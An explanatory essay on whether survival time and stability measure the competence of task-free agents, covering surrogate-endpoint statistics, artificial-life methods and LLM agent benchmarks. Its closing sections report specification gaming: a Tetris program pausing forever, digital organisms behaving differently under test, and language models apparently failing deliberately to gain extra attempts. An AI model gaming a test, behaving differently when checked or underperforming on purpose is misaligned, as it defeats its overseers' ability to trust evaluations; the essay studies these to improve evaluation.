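The standard (Pearson) correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²),

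where x is survival, y is the probe score, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages, 11 and 6.8. For agent A, the product in the top line is (−10) × (−6.8) = 68. The other four agents add only 2.2, 2.4, 6.6 and 4.8, so the total is 84. The bottom line is √(130 × 58.8) ≈ 87.4, and r is 0.96.

Without agent A, the averages are 13.5 and 8.5, the numerator is −1, the denominator is √(5 × 1) ≈ 2.24, and r is −0.45. The near-perfect correlation came almost entirely from the gap between agent A, which doesn't work, and the four agents that do.

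The correlation of −0.45 isn't evidence that longer-lived agents are worse. There are six ways to distribute two scores of 9 and two of 8 among four agents, and four of them give a correlation at least that far from zero. These data support the claim that survival time can identify a broken agent, but they don't help determine which of the four working agents is best.

A rank correlation is harder to distort because it uses only the order of the agents. For all five agents it is 0.32, because agent A counts only as last place, however far it is from the others. Evaluators should report the correlation with and without the baselines, and publish the individual points so that readers can see what produces it.

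### A model study, without survival

Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020), in *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, ran a similar test of other measures. They recorded seven agents in three Atari games, Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge, and five of the seven in a version of Minecraft where the task is to chop wood. This gave 26 agent–environment pairings and about 2.1 billion time steps. The agents were a no-op agent, a random agent, one trained on the game's reward, and two kinds of curious agent, each trained both with and without the reward.

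They shrank each screen image to 8 by 8 pixels with four brightness levels so they could count how often each image occurred. From these counts they calculated three intrinsic objectives for each agent.

Input entropy measures how varied the agent's experience is. If pᵢ is the share of time the agent sees image i, the input entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. It is 0 for an agent that always sees the same image and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for one that divides its time equally among four. In Breakout, the random agent scored 7.9, which is equivalent to seeing about 2,800 images equally often. The highest-scoring agent reached 16.6, equivalent to about 17 million.

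Information gain measures how much the agent's experience could teach it about how the environment works. The calculation assumes no initial knowledge of which image follows each combination of image and action, then finds how much the agent's record reduces that uncertainty. Matusch and colleagues counted each observed transition only once, because seeing it again in a nearly deterministic game adds little. When they used raw counts instead, the correlation between information gain and task reward changed from 0.49 to −0.44.

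Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions influence what it sees next:

empowerment = H(a | x) − H(a | x, x′),

where x is the current image, a is the action, x′ is the next image and H is entropy. Imagine an agent that chooses left or right with equal probability. If the two actions lead to visibly different images, the next image reveals which one the agent chose, and empowerment is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If both lead to the same image, empowerment is 0.

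The researchers compared these objectives with two criterion measures. One was the reward for the game's own task. The other, human similarity, was the number of images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw. If an agent saw 300 images and people saw 100, with 80 in common, human similarity would be 80/320 = 0.25. The correlations across the 26 pairings were:

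| Correlation with | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Human similarity | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

All three measures correlated more strongly with similarity to human behaviour than with task reward. Matusch and colleagues concluded that intrinsic objectives may be a better guide than task rewards for building agents that behave like human players. Whether human-like exploration counts as competence depends on the agent's intended use.

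The study did not include survival time among its measures, so its results, including the figure of 0.89, are not evidence that survival time tracks competence.

The correlations also differ widely between games, which the combined figures don't show. Each combined figure is the average of the four within-game correlations, weighted by the number of agents. Input entropy's correlation with task reward is 0.54 overall, but 0.98 in Minecraft, 0.85 in Breakout, 0.28 in Seaquest and 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. Matusch and colleagues treated the separate figures as exploratory because each comes from only five or seven agents.

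The no-op agent has the same effect here as agent A in the invented example. It had the lowest input entropy and human similarity in every environment, and no agent earned less reward. Recalculating input entropy's correlations from the published values without it gives:

| Game | With task reward, all agents | Without no-op | With human similarity, all agents | Without no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
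| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | −0.12 | 0.83 | 0.05 |

In Minecraft, every agent except the no-op agent earned between 0.0011 and 0.0013 reward per step, so the 0.98 correlation there mostly reflects the difference between acting and doing nothing. Empowerment's correlation with task reward changed sign in Breakout, from 0.48 to −0.32. Nearly every action in Breakout moves the paddle, so the random agent had the highest empowerment, even though it earned about a twentieth of the best agent's reward.

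Each of these recalculated figures is based on six agents, so they are very uncertain. They suggest that the measures separate active agents from idle ones better than they rank the active ones, except in Breakout.

Some of the agreement with human similarity may also come from how the researchers calculated human similarity. Input entropy and human similarity both depend on which images the agent reached, so an agent that sees very little will score low on both. When the researchers compared how often agents and people saw each image, instead of whether they saw it at all, input entropy's correlation with human similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.77, and task reward's correlation with human similarity fell from 0.67 to 0.26.

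*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later study. The researchers let 26 children and 24 adults play Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for up to 20 minutes without telling them what to aim for. They compared the same three kinds of objective with the achievements each player unlocked, such as making a tool. Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no significant relationship. The researchers suggest that a player can gain plenty of information by trying every action everywhere, even though most of those actions do nothing.

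The two studies are hard to compare because they use the same names for different formulas. Matusch and colleagues measured the influence an agent's actions actually had, whereas Lidayan and colleagues calculated the most influence a player could have had in each situation and added this up across situations. Lidayan and colleagues also counted what the player was carrying as part of the situation. Many achievements consist of collecting or making things, so entropy and achievement in their study partly measure the same events.

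Lidayan and colleagues did not test whether survival time tracks competence, and it seems that nobody has yet published such a test for task-free agents. Their recordings would allow a first attempt. A Crafter character dies when its health reaches zero, and the player then starts again in a new world. Researchers could check whether the people who kept their characters alive longest unlocked the most achievements. They would need to compare achievements over equal amounts of playing time, because a longer life gives a player more time to unlock them.

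### Why a correlation isn't enough

Medical researchers often want to replace an outcome that takes years to observe, such as death, with one they can measure sooner, such as tumour size. They call the replacement a surrogate endpoint. Survival time is also a surrogate when an evaluator uses it to judge whether a new component makes an agent more competent.

A surrogate can correlate well with an outcome and still wrongly predict a treatment's effect on that outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, a type of irregular heartbeat. Patients with more arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it significantly increased deaths from heart disease.

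*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) showed that a treatment can improve a surrogate measure and worsen the true outcome even if the two are perfectly correlated within each group of patients. The same can happen with agents. Suppose an ordinary agent's probe score is always twice its survival time in days, and an agent with a new component always scores twice its survival time minus 10, so the correlation is 1 in both groups. If the component raises average survival from 10 days to 12, the average score falls from 20 to 14.

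In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter standard. In the account by Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Researchers usually turn this into four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of multiple sclerosis, lists as follows:

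1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The fourth condition does most of the work. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, it requires that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

In other words, somebody who knows the surrogate learns nothing more about the outcome by finding out which treatment the patient received.

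### Testing a new memory module

Suppose a developer wants to know whether survival time can show if a new memory module makes agents more competent. The evaluator starts 200 runs of the same agent and adds the module to 100 of them, chosen at random. Z is whether the agent has the module, S is whether it survives for at least ten days, and T is whether its last saved copy solves a withheld probe task.

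Without the module, 40 of the 100 agents survive for ten days. Of these, 75% solve the probe, compared with 25% of the agents that die sooner, so 45 solve it in all. With the module, 80 agents survive for ten days. The table shows three possible results for the probe:

| | Success among long-lived agents | Success among short-lived agents | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | 75% | 25% | 45% |
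| With the module, result 1 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| With the module, result 2 | 90% | 50% | 82% |
| With the module, result 3 | 45% | 20% | 40% |

Result 1 meets all four conditions. The module helps only by keeping more agents alive long enough to gain experience, and agents that live equally long perform equally well with or without it.

In result 2, the module also helps agents solve problems directly. Survival time correctly indicates that the module helps, but it accounts for only 20 of the 37 percentage points of improvement, so the fourth condition fails. A developer who compared modules by survival time alone would undervalue this one.

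Result 3 corresponds to the heart drug example. The module doubles the number of long-lived agents, and long-lived agents do better than short-lived ones in both groups, but overall success falls from 45% to 40%. This could happen if the module led agents to repeat safe routines instead of learning anything new.

With real data, the evaluator would test the fourth condition with a regression such as

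log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bZ + cS,

where p is the probability of solving the probe. This is the type of model that *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* uses for some of the other conditions. The fourth condition requires b to be 0. A result that is merely "not significant" is weak evidence for this, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. The evaluator should report the confidence interval for b and check that it excludes any effect large enough to matter.

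A second difficulty is that the evaluator randomises the module but not survival. An agent that starts beside a library and a food store may live longer and learn more. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that the fourth condition does not account for common causes like this, and that adjusting for the surrogate isn't the same as controlling it in an experiment.

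Evaluators of simulated agents have an advantage over doctors because they can control survival directly. They could take agents without the module and restore the energy of a random half whenever it runs low. If the agents with restored energy live as long as those with the module but solve fewer probes, the module must do something besides prolonging life. Restoring energy also changes what the agents need to learn, which limits this check.

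### Checking several changes at once

An experiment with one module shows only whether survival time works as a surrogate for that module. Buyse, Saad and colleagues say in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) that the Prentice criteria remain conceptually important but haven't led to convincing claims that a surrogate is valid. They recommend asking separately whether individual patients with a better surrogate have a better outcome, and whether, across many trials, treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

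A measure can predict how individual patients will fare even when it is a poor guide to which treatments work. Doctors sometimes give breast-cancer patients drugs before surgery and then check whether any tumour remains. In an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no tumour left had less than half the risk of relapse or a similar event (hazard ratio 0.44). But across the trials, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no tumour left explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on these later events. By contrast, in eight trials of treatment after surgery for one type of breast cancer, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival.

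To answer the second question for agents, an evaluator would need to test several modifications, such as a memory module, a planning tool and a new prompt, each in its own randomised comparison. The evaluator would then plot the change in survival time against the change in probe score, with one point per modification. Many studies of agents could answer only the first question, because they compare existing agents without modifying them.

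Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a surrogate may work for individuals but not for treatments, and all three apply to agents. A treatment can affect the outcome directly, as in results 2 and 3. A common cause can produce the correlation, as the well-placed library does. Doctors may also change a patient's treatment after seeing a poor surrogate result. An operator who restarts or repairs agents with falling energy does much the same, which can hide a real difference between two modules.

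A surrogate can also stop working as conditions change. In ten trials in advanced colorectal cancer, run when patients had few further treatments available, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their disease getting worse explained 98% of the variation in its effect on overall survival. In a more recent set of 22 trials, it explained 46%. Evaluators should expect something similar when they change the model, the harness or the environment, and repeat the validation after a major change.

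Correlation across trials can also mislead. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* reports, from a simulation study of cancer screening, that the correlation can be significant for an invalid surrogate and far below 1 for a valid one. Researchers can also use the surrogate threshold effect, which Weir and Taylor describe as the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify concluding that the true outcome also improves. If past modifications imply a threshold of four extra days of survival, a two-day gain from a module isn't yet enough to conclude that the module makes agents more competent.

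### Subtracting persistence due to chance

Validation against probe tasks doesn't show how much of an agent's survival was luck. Artificial life researchers have a method for a related problem, telling whether a gene has lasted because it is useful or only because nothing happened to remove it.

Their method, evolutionary activity statistics, comes from Mark Bedau and Norman Packard. It gives each component of an evolving system, such as a gene, a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. If Δᵢ(τ) is 1 when component i exists at time τ and 0 otherwise, its activity at time t is

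aᵢ(t) = Δᵢ(0) + Δᵢ(1) + … + Δᵢ(t),

provided that it still exists at t. If it has disappeared, its activity is zero. Total activity is the sum over all components, and mean activity is the total divided by the number of components present.

Useless genes can also persist for a while, so researchers run a second population called a neutral shadow. Whenever an individual dies or two reproduce in the real population, the same happens to randomly chosen individuals in the shadow, with the same mutation rate. Being well adapted therefore gives no advantage in the shadow. Subtracting the shadow's activity from the real population's should leave the persistence that comes from adaptation. If this excess activity keeps growing while new adaptive components keep appearing, the method classifies the evolution as unbounded.

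In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon applied the test to Geb, a world of up to 400 simulated organisms on a 20-by-20 grid. The organisms' genes specify neural networks that control turning, moving, fighting and reproducing. Geb passed, and Channon describes it as the first autonomous artificial system to do so. He then looked for faults in the test.

Channon's main objection was that the shadow starts out like the real population but, after millions of steps, contains different genes in different arrangements, so it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population. He also objected to the use of mean activity. When the number of components is limited, a single gene that never disappears is enough to make the mean grow forever, even if every other gene soon vanishes. The median would show what happens to a typical gene, but with the original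 shadow it grew in both populations, so he could draw no firm conclusion from it.

He solved this by resetting the shadow to match the real population after each snapshot, taken every 1,000 steps, and comparing individual components instead of totals. A component gains a point if it lasts until the next snapshot in the real population but not in the shadow, and loses a point if the reverse happens. For example, a gene might exist in the real population at five snapshots in a row but in the shadow only at the first, third and fourth. Its ordinary activity is 5, but its normalised activity is 2, because random selection removed it from the shadow twice.

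Useless genes should gain and lose points equally often, so the most negative score in a run indicates how high a score could rise by chance. In 20 runs, no score fell as low as −30, so Channon treated scores of 30 or more as evidence of adaptation. Geb also passed the revised test, with growing median activity, although three of the 20 runs effectively died out and two more stagnated. A run of several million steps can't prove that growth will never stop, and Channon concluded only that there is reason to believe Geb's evolution is unbounded.

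An evaluator can adapt the idea to a single agent by asking how long a random agent would have lasted in its place. Suppose an agent survives all 15 days in a simulated town, but random agents that start on day 1 reach day 15 in only 10% of runs. The environment is clearly dangerous. By day 10, though, the agent may have built a shelter and stored food, while the random agents are still living in the open. Their situations are then no longer comparable, which is Channon's objection to the original shadow.

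To apply his solution, the evaluator saves the agent's state every morning and starts 100 copies that act at random until the next day. If an average of 4% of the copies die each day, acting at random from the agent's own situations would give a 0.96¹⁵ ≈ 54% chance of surviving all 15 days. The agent's daily choices therefore seem to matter much less than the first comparison suggested.

But with the reset, the better the agent prepares, the less credit it gets for surviving, because its shelter and food protect the random copies too. Similarly, useful genes in Geb often had many spare copies, which let them survive long periods of random selection, so subtracting the shadow lowered their scores. Evaluators should run both comparisons. The random agents that start on day 1 show how much all of the agent's choices contributed to its survival, and the daily copies show how much its survival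 still depended on its choices each day.

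## Where survival and stability misjudge competence

Suppose two agents each start with 20 units of energy and die when it runs out. One does nothing, which costs 1 unit per step, so it lives exactly 20 steps. The other forages, which costs 2 units per step, and at each step it finds food worth 5 units with probability p. On average the forager loses 2 − 5p units per step. As long as that number is positive, its expected life is about

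20 / (2 − 5p) steps.

The exact value is up to 5% higher, because a forager with 1 unit left can still take a step that costs 2.

| Chance of finding food | Average loss per step | Forager's expected life | Runs in which the forager dies before the idle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | about 40 steps | 19% |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | about 20 steps | 53% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | about 13 steps | 91% |

The forager follows the same policy in all three worlds, and only the food supply differs. On average, it outlives the idle agent in the first world, survives equally long in the second and dies sooner in the third. The tie is misleading because a few lucky runs raise the forager's average. In a typical run at p = 0.2, the forager dies before the idle agent.

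Measuring stability doesn't help here, because each agent repeats a single action and so both look perfectly stable. Suppose instead that p switches between 0.3 and 0.1, spending half the time at each value, and that a third agent forages when food is common and rests when it is rare. This agent loses 0.75 units per step on average and lives about 27 steps, compared with about 20 for the other two. It is the most competent of the three, but also the only one whose behaviour changes.

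### When most agents can survive

Lin and colleagues ran 14 language models for seven hours in one shared instance of their game, *ASIWorld*, using the same harness for all of them. They scored each system from 0 to 100 on survival, combat, building and crafting. The survival score is not a survival time, since characters can recover from starvation. It is

100 × (F + 2A + 2U + 3M) / 8,

where F is the share of 11 foods the agent has eaten or held, A is the share of three farming steps it has completed, U is the share of the time it kept food and energy from running out, and M is the share of five cooked meals it has made.

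Most systems managed the basic tasks. Eleven kept themselves fed and rested at least 85% of the time, ten completed all three farming steps, and twelve finished at least nine of the game's ten introductory courses. The table shows the eight systems with the closest survival scores, plus Gemini 4 Argon.

| System | Survival | Combat | Building | Crafting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60.9 | 31.4 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 48.7 |
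| Claude Opus 5 | 60.6 | 3.9 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 47.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 59.6 | 23.7 | 72.7 | 49.7 | 46.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 60.6 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9 | 8.5 | 72.7 | 42.9 | 38.9 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 59.7 | 2.5 | 63.6 | 30.0 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 60.5 | 7.7 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 50.0 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 40.3 | 2.8 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 44.9 |

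The first eight systems score within 1.3 points of one another on survival, but their overall scores range from 29.6 to 48.7. Only two of the 14 systems, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, defeated any of the game's bosses.

Survival scores levelled off at about 61 because no system cooked more than one kind of meal. Under the formula, an agent that farms fully, never runs out of food or energy, cooks one meal and tries three foods scores 60.9, the highest score any system reached. The measure therefore stopped distinguishing between the better systems at a score well below its nominal maximum.

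The survival measure also penalised a strong system, Gemini 4 Argon, which ranks eleventh of 14 on survival. If survival is removed from the overall score and the other three parts keep their relative weights, Gemini 4 Argon comes first with 46.0, just ahead of Opus 5.5 with 45.7. Across all 14 systems, the correlation between survival and this reduced score is 0.43.

The number of actions was no better a guide to competence. Gemini 4 Argon took 1,935 actions, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 and scored 25.2 overall. MiMo V2.6 Pro tried to build on unsuitable ground 468 times before it found a valid site, and a measure of persistence would count all those attempts as continued interaction.

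The stronger systems also progressed in bursts. They spent long periods reading the guides and debugging programs to control their characters, then advanced quickly once a program worked. Systems that mostly issued one command at a time soon plateaued. Because Rath's index uses a fixed early baseline, it would probably show more drift in the systems that progressed.

The game gave these agents some task direction through introductory courses, progress counters and hints about the next step, and the counters seem to have influenced when agents stopped. Five systems built all 37 pieces of a shelter. Three of them then fitted a door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone, but Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on without one once the counter read 37 out of 37, and each lost 27 building points as a result. An agent without counters might have stopped sooner, or built something that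 earned no points.

A score of zero doesn't show that a system lacks an ability. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 never started a shelter, but an agent that spends its time in dungeons has less time to build. Lin and colleagues report a single seven-hour run and say that repeated runs are needed to distinguish such choices from limits on ability. The clustering of survival scores is less likely to be an accident of one run, because it appeared in eight systems that otherwise behaved very differently.

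### When agents that achieve more die more often

*ASIWorld* shows that survival time varies little when most systems can survive easily. In the *OpenKAGE* experiments, agents died often and survival time varied widely, but it was still a poor way to rank them.

The agents spent their 30 days in the building game Minecraft, on its hard setting. They set their own daily goals and had standing directions to survive, explore and build. Agents worked in groups of three, each in its own copy of the world, and shared written lessons and small programs called skills. The control agents used the same model and could also plan, but kept no memory from one day to the next. Agents that died returned to the game with their possessions, so the experimenters counted deaths instead of measuring survival time.

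*OpenKAGE* reports these results for 30 agents in each condition:

| Model | Deaths per agent, control | Deaths per agent, with shared knowledge | Agents with diamond tools, control | Agents with diamond tools, with shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.9 | 16.2 | 16 | 24 |
| GLM-5.3 | 33.4 | 28.6 | 21 | 28 |
| hy4-preview | 47.0 | 15.6 | 29 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9 | 42.1 | 15 | 10 |

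Shared knowledge reduced deaths with all four models. More agents also made diamond tools with the first two models, but fewer did with the other two. With hy4-preview, the control agents died three times as often as the agents with shared knowledge, yet more than twice as many of them made diamond tools.

The results were different for obsidian, a harder milestone. Obsidian is a rock that forms where water meets lava, and players need it to build a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether. On all four models, some agents with shared knowledge obtained it, but none of the 120 control agents did. Even if deaths had predicted diamond tools perfectly, an evaluator would still have had to decide which achievement counts as competence.

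The experimenters also ran two older systems, Voyager and Echo, on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Echo's agents died 73.6 times each on average, yet 26 of 30 made diamond tools, two more than with *OpenKAGE* and ten more than in the control group. Voyager's agents died 228.9 times each on average, and nearly all stopped at iron tools. Ranking the systems by deaths would correctly put Voyager last, but it would also put Echo below the control. The experimenters had removed Voyager's ready-made routines for jobs such as mining and crafting, so its result is weak evidence about the original system.

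Echo's agents could do well despite dying often because death set them back so little. They died about every ten hours of game time, and those that made diamond tools made their first on day 15.8 on average. If the first death had been final, few would have lasted that long. The same agents could therefore look capable or useless depending on whether death is final, a rule the evaluator may have chosen for convenience.

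Removing parts of *OpenKAGE* produced the same mismatch. Without its private memory of events and places, agents died an average of 11.6 times each, the lowest figure in the study, but none obtained obsidian, compared with six of 30 using the full system. This comparison is only suggestive because few agents obtained obsidian and the death rates overlap across runs, ranging from 5.0 to 17.7 per agent without this memory and from 9.7 to 26.0 with it. The paper also warns against reading much into small differences.

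The death counts only partly support *OpenKAGE*'s account of a shift towards the dangers of deeper exploration. On DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, combat deaths fell from 22.2 to 10.5 per agent. Subtracting combat deaths from the totals leaves 5.7 other deaths per agent in both groups, so non-combat deaths rose from 20% to 35% of the total only because combat deaths fell. The GLM-5.3 results are better evidence of a real shift. Drowning became more frequent, and more agents obtained obsidian than with any other model. Obtaining obsidian means working beside water and lava.

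Changing behaviour also helped these agents improve. Agents running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rewrote skills 232 times, nearly always after a failure. In the 151 cases where an agent used the skill again, the share of calls that failed fell from 31.3% before the revision to 7.3% after it. Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, since agents revised skills after unusually bad results. Still, an evaluator who counted every change to an agent's tools as instability would have penalised these repairs.

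All of these runs used the same generated world and starting point. Lava or deep water near that point could have affected how often agents drowned and how easily they found obsidian. The results show that fewer deaths don't always mean greater achievement, but not how often this would happen in other worlds.

### Making the world harder

An evaluator who finds that nearly every agent survives can add more threats. This often does make survival more informative. Suppose agent A escapes each threat with probability 0.9 and agent B with probability 0.8:

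| Number of threats | A survives them all | B survives them all | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 6 | 53% | 26% | 27 points |
| 20 | 12% | 1% | 11 points |

With one threat, both agents usually survive, and with twenty, both usually die. Their survival differs most at numbers in between. A pilot study with a few agents of known ability could find a suitable number.

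But making the world harder isn't enough, because added threats only separate agents by how well they handle those threats. In the first example, cutting the food supply from p = 0.3 to p = 0.1 makes the world harder but puts the idle agent ahead. Extra predators might reward hiding, and higher prices might reward buying less. In the *OpenKAGE* study, the world was hard enough that average deaths ranged from 11.6 to 228.9 per agent, yet agents with fewer deaths often achieved less.

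The reply is stronger if only the ability of interest can overcome the new threat, the same condition that applied to natural selection. For example, a long winter that kills any agent without stored food would test planning. But storing enough food is then a task with a known success condition, even if nobody tells the agent about it. A saved copy of the agent could face the same problem as a probe task, with less interference from other causes of death.

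### Survival as a pass mark

If more survival isn't always better, an evaluator can require a minimum amount and give no credit beyond it. Researchers in artificial life call such a requirement a minimal criterion. The idea came from work on robots that searched for new behaviour in a maze. When the robots could leave the maze, the search mostly produced pointless ways of wandering outside, so the researchers considered a robot's novelty only if it stayed within the walls.

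In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley tested how demanding such a requirement should be. Their simulated world, Chromaria, contains creatures with coloured bodies and evolved neural networks. To reproduce, a creature must move away from its birthplace and plant itself where the ground's colours are similar to its own. Every creature that matches well enough can reproduce, and a closer match gives no further advantage. Planted bodies become part of the ground, which gives later creatures new colours to match.

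The researchers ran the world 50 times, for 350,000 reproductions each, and varied only the criterion. To measure variety, they divided the possible body colours into 216 groups and counted how many appeared during a run:

| Required colour match | Runs | Colour groups filled, average | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | Little change from the first creature |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, orderly change |
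| 75% | 10 | 216 | Widest range of behaviour |
| No criterion | 10 | 216 | Early chaos, then stagnation |

Creatures that differed much from their ancestors rarely managed to plant under the strictest criterion. With no criterion, every creature reproduced regardless of its behaviour, and the population eventually lost the ability even to try planting. Many creatures crashed into walls.

Judged by the number of colours alone, the world with no criterion would have tied with the best world. Soros and colleagues could tell them apart by the success rate of planting attempts, which roughly doubled over time in the worlds with a criterion and fell to zero in the world without one.

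Chromaria is only an analogy for evaluating single agents, because its criterion is matching colours rather than staying alive and its results describe populations over many generations. But the *ASIWorld* scores clearly show the danger of setting a requirement too high. A pass mark of 40 on survival would admit 11 of the 14 systems, including Gemini 4 Argon. A pass mark of 60 would admit six. It would reject Sonnet 5.5, which came third overall but missed the mark by 0.4 points, and accept DeepSeek V4 Flash, which came ninth.

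The pass mark should therefore depend on how long the evaluator needs to observe the agent. In the foraging example, suppose the evaluator needs 12 steps to see how each agent looks for food. At p = 0.2, the forager survives 12 steps in 89% of runs and the idle agent always does. Both would normally pass, and the evaluator could then compare them on finding food, where the idle agent scores zero. If the pass mark were 20 steps, the forager would fail in 53% of runs.

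A pass mark for survival doesn't detect idleness by itself, so it has to be combined with tests of responsiveness and ability. Its advantage is that an agent can't make up for failing those tests by surviving longer. Stability can also have a pass mark. An operator might require an agent to keep its promises and maintain readable records without preferring the agent whose behaviour changes least.

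### Selecting agents for survival

Survival becomes a less reliable measure once developers use it to choose which agents to keep. Suppose they start with 100 agents in the world where p = 0.1, of which 90 forage and 10 do nothing. They keep every agent that lives at least 20 steps and fill the population back up to 100 with copies of the survivors. All the idle agents pass, but only about 9% of the foragers do, so idle agents make up 56% of the population after one round and 93% after two. The developers did not intend this result, and no agent had to understand the rule to produce it. If the requirement were 21 steps, every idle agent would fail and about 4% of the foragers would pass.

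Programs have found less obvious ways to avoid losing. In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy described a program that learned to play Nintendo games. It used recordings of human play to work out which numbers in the console's memory usually rise as a player makes progress, then searched for button presses that raised them. It played Tetris badly. When the blocks had almost reached the top and the next move would lose the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. The game could then last forever by the clock, without any more moves. Murphy hadn't trained the program to maximise survival time, but a developer who trained a program to do that, and measured the time by the clock, would reward the same trick.

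*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues) describes a case involving digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and evolve. The biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop a population from evolving faster reproduction. Whenever a mutation appeared, he tested the mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test while still reproducing quickly outside it.

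Ofria then made the test inputs resemble the normal ones. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking reproduction rates in the main population. The organisms did not need to be aware of the test to pass it, because selection kept whichever variants passed. Selecting agents by a short survival trial will probably have a similar result if the trial differs from normal operation in a way that can affect behaviour.

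### The claim that survival cannot be gamed

In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) argue that selection by survival avoids reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score was meant to represent. They say their method makes "proxy optimisation impossible".

The experimenters gave copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, access to sealed networks of simulated computers. The model wrote programs, ran them and saw the results. The experimenters kept a run's record for training only if the run had increased the storage space available to the agent. After collecting about 4,500 records, they trained a new version of the model and repeated the process. They trained 13 versions in each of three lineages, which used different selections of earlier records for training.

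They argue that gaining storage helps the agent persist because storage can hold backup copies of it. A strategy that exploited the reward without helping the agent persist would use up the resource it depends on and die out. The method does have one advantage over asking people or another model to grade the agent's work, which is that a persuasive explanation can't change whether a program increases the available space.

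But the quantity that determined what went into training was storage gained. For a run τ, the selection rule was

S(τ) = 1 if ΔR(τ) > 0, and 0 otherwise,

where ΔR is the change in storage. Storage might help an agent survive, but it is a proxy for survival. No version had to survive on the storage it had gained, either. In one lineage, average gains in separate test runs fell from 17.5 gigabytes at version 11 to 9.8 at version 12, and the experimenters still went on to train version 13.

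The initial instructions also gave the agents an overall goal, which was to find and free up space for future backups. Storage gained was a score for this assigned goal, so it was an extrinsic reward. The experiment therefore can't show what an agent without a task would do under pressure to survive.

Resets weaken the argument further. The experimenters replaced a simulated network when an agent's actions had left it too damaged to use, so an agent that gained space by ruining its surroundings did not have to survive in them afterwards. Dodgson and colleagues note that selection depends only on how a strategy performs in the current environment, with no explicit pressure for it to keep working in future. Their argument relies on such pressure to eliminate strategies that help an agent now but undermine its survival later.

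The training could reward something other than good work. In two of the three lineages, the share of programs that passed on the first attempt fell to zero at version 6 and stayed there. Dodgson and colleagues think the models learned to fail deliberately so they could use the extra debugging attempts to explore.

The experimenters gave equal credit to every response in a run that eventually gained storage, including programs that had failed at first, so training gave no extra reward for getting a program right the first time. This may be a simpler explanation for the fall in the first-attempt pass rate. It doesn't explain why the rate fell all the way to zero, but it means the result isn't clear evidence of a deliberate strategy. At version 10 of one lineage, 94% of programs ran successfully although none passed at the first attempt, so "passing" must have meant something other than running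 without an error.

None of this proves that the models hacked the measure, but it shows that the design leaves them room to do so. An independent test of competence gives a better idea of what the selection achieved. Dodgson and colleagues tested the models on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems:

| Model | Storage gained per test run, version 1 | Version 13 | HumanEval, first attempt, version 13 |
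|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage trained on all earlier records | 5.2 GB | 25.6 GB | 75.6% |
| Lineage trained on the three latest sets | 5.7 GB | 14.9 GB | 74.1% |
| Lineage trained on the three best sets | 7.3 GB | 9.5 GB | 74.2% |

The original model solved 77.6% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. In the most successful lineage, storage gains grew almost fivefold while the HumanEval score fell by two percentage points. Dodgson and colleagues reasonably take the small fall as a sign that the models kept their general skills, but the growth in storage did not reflect growth in general programming ability.

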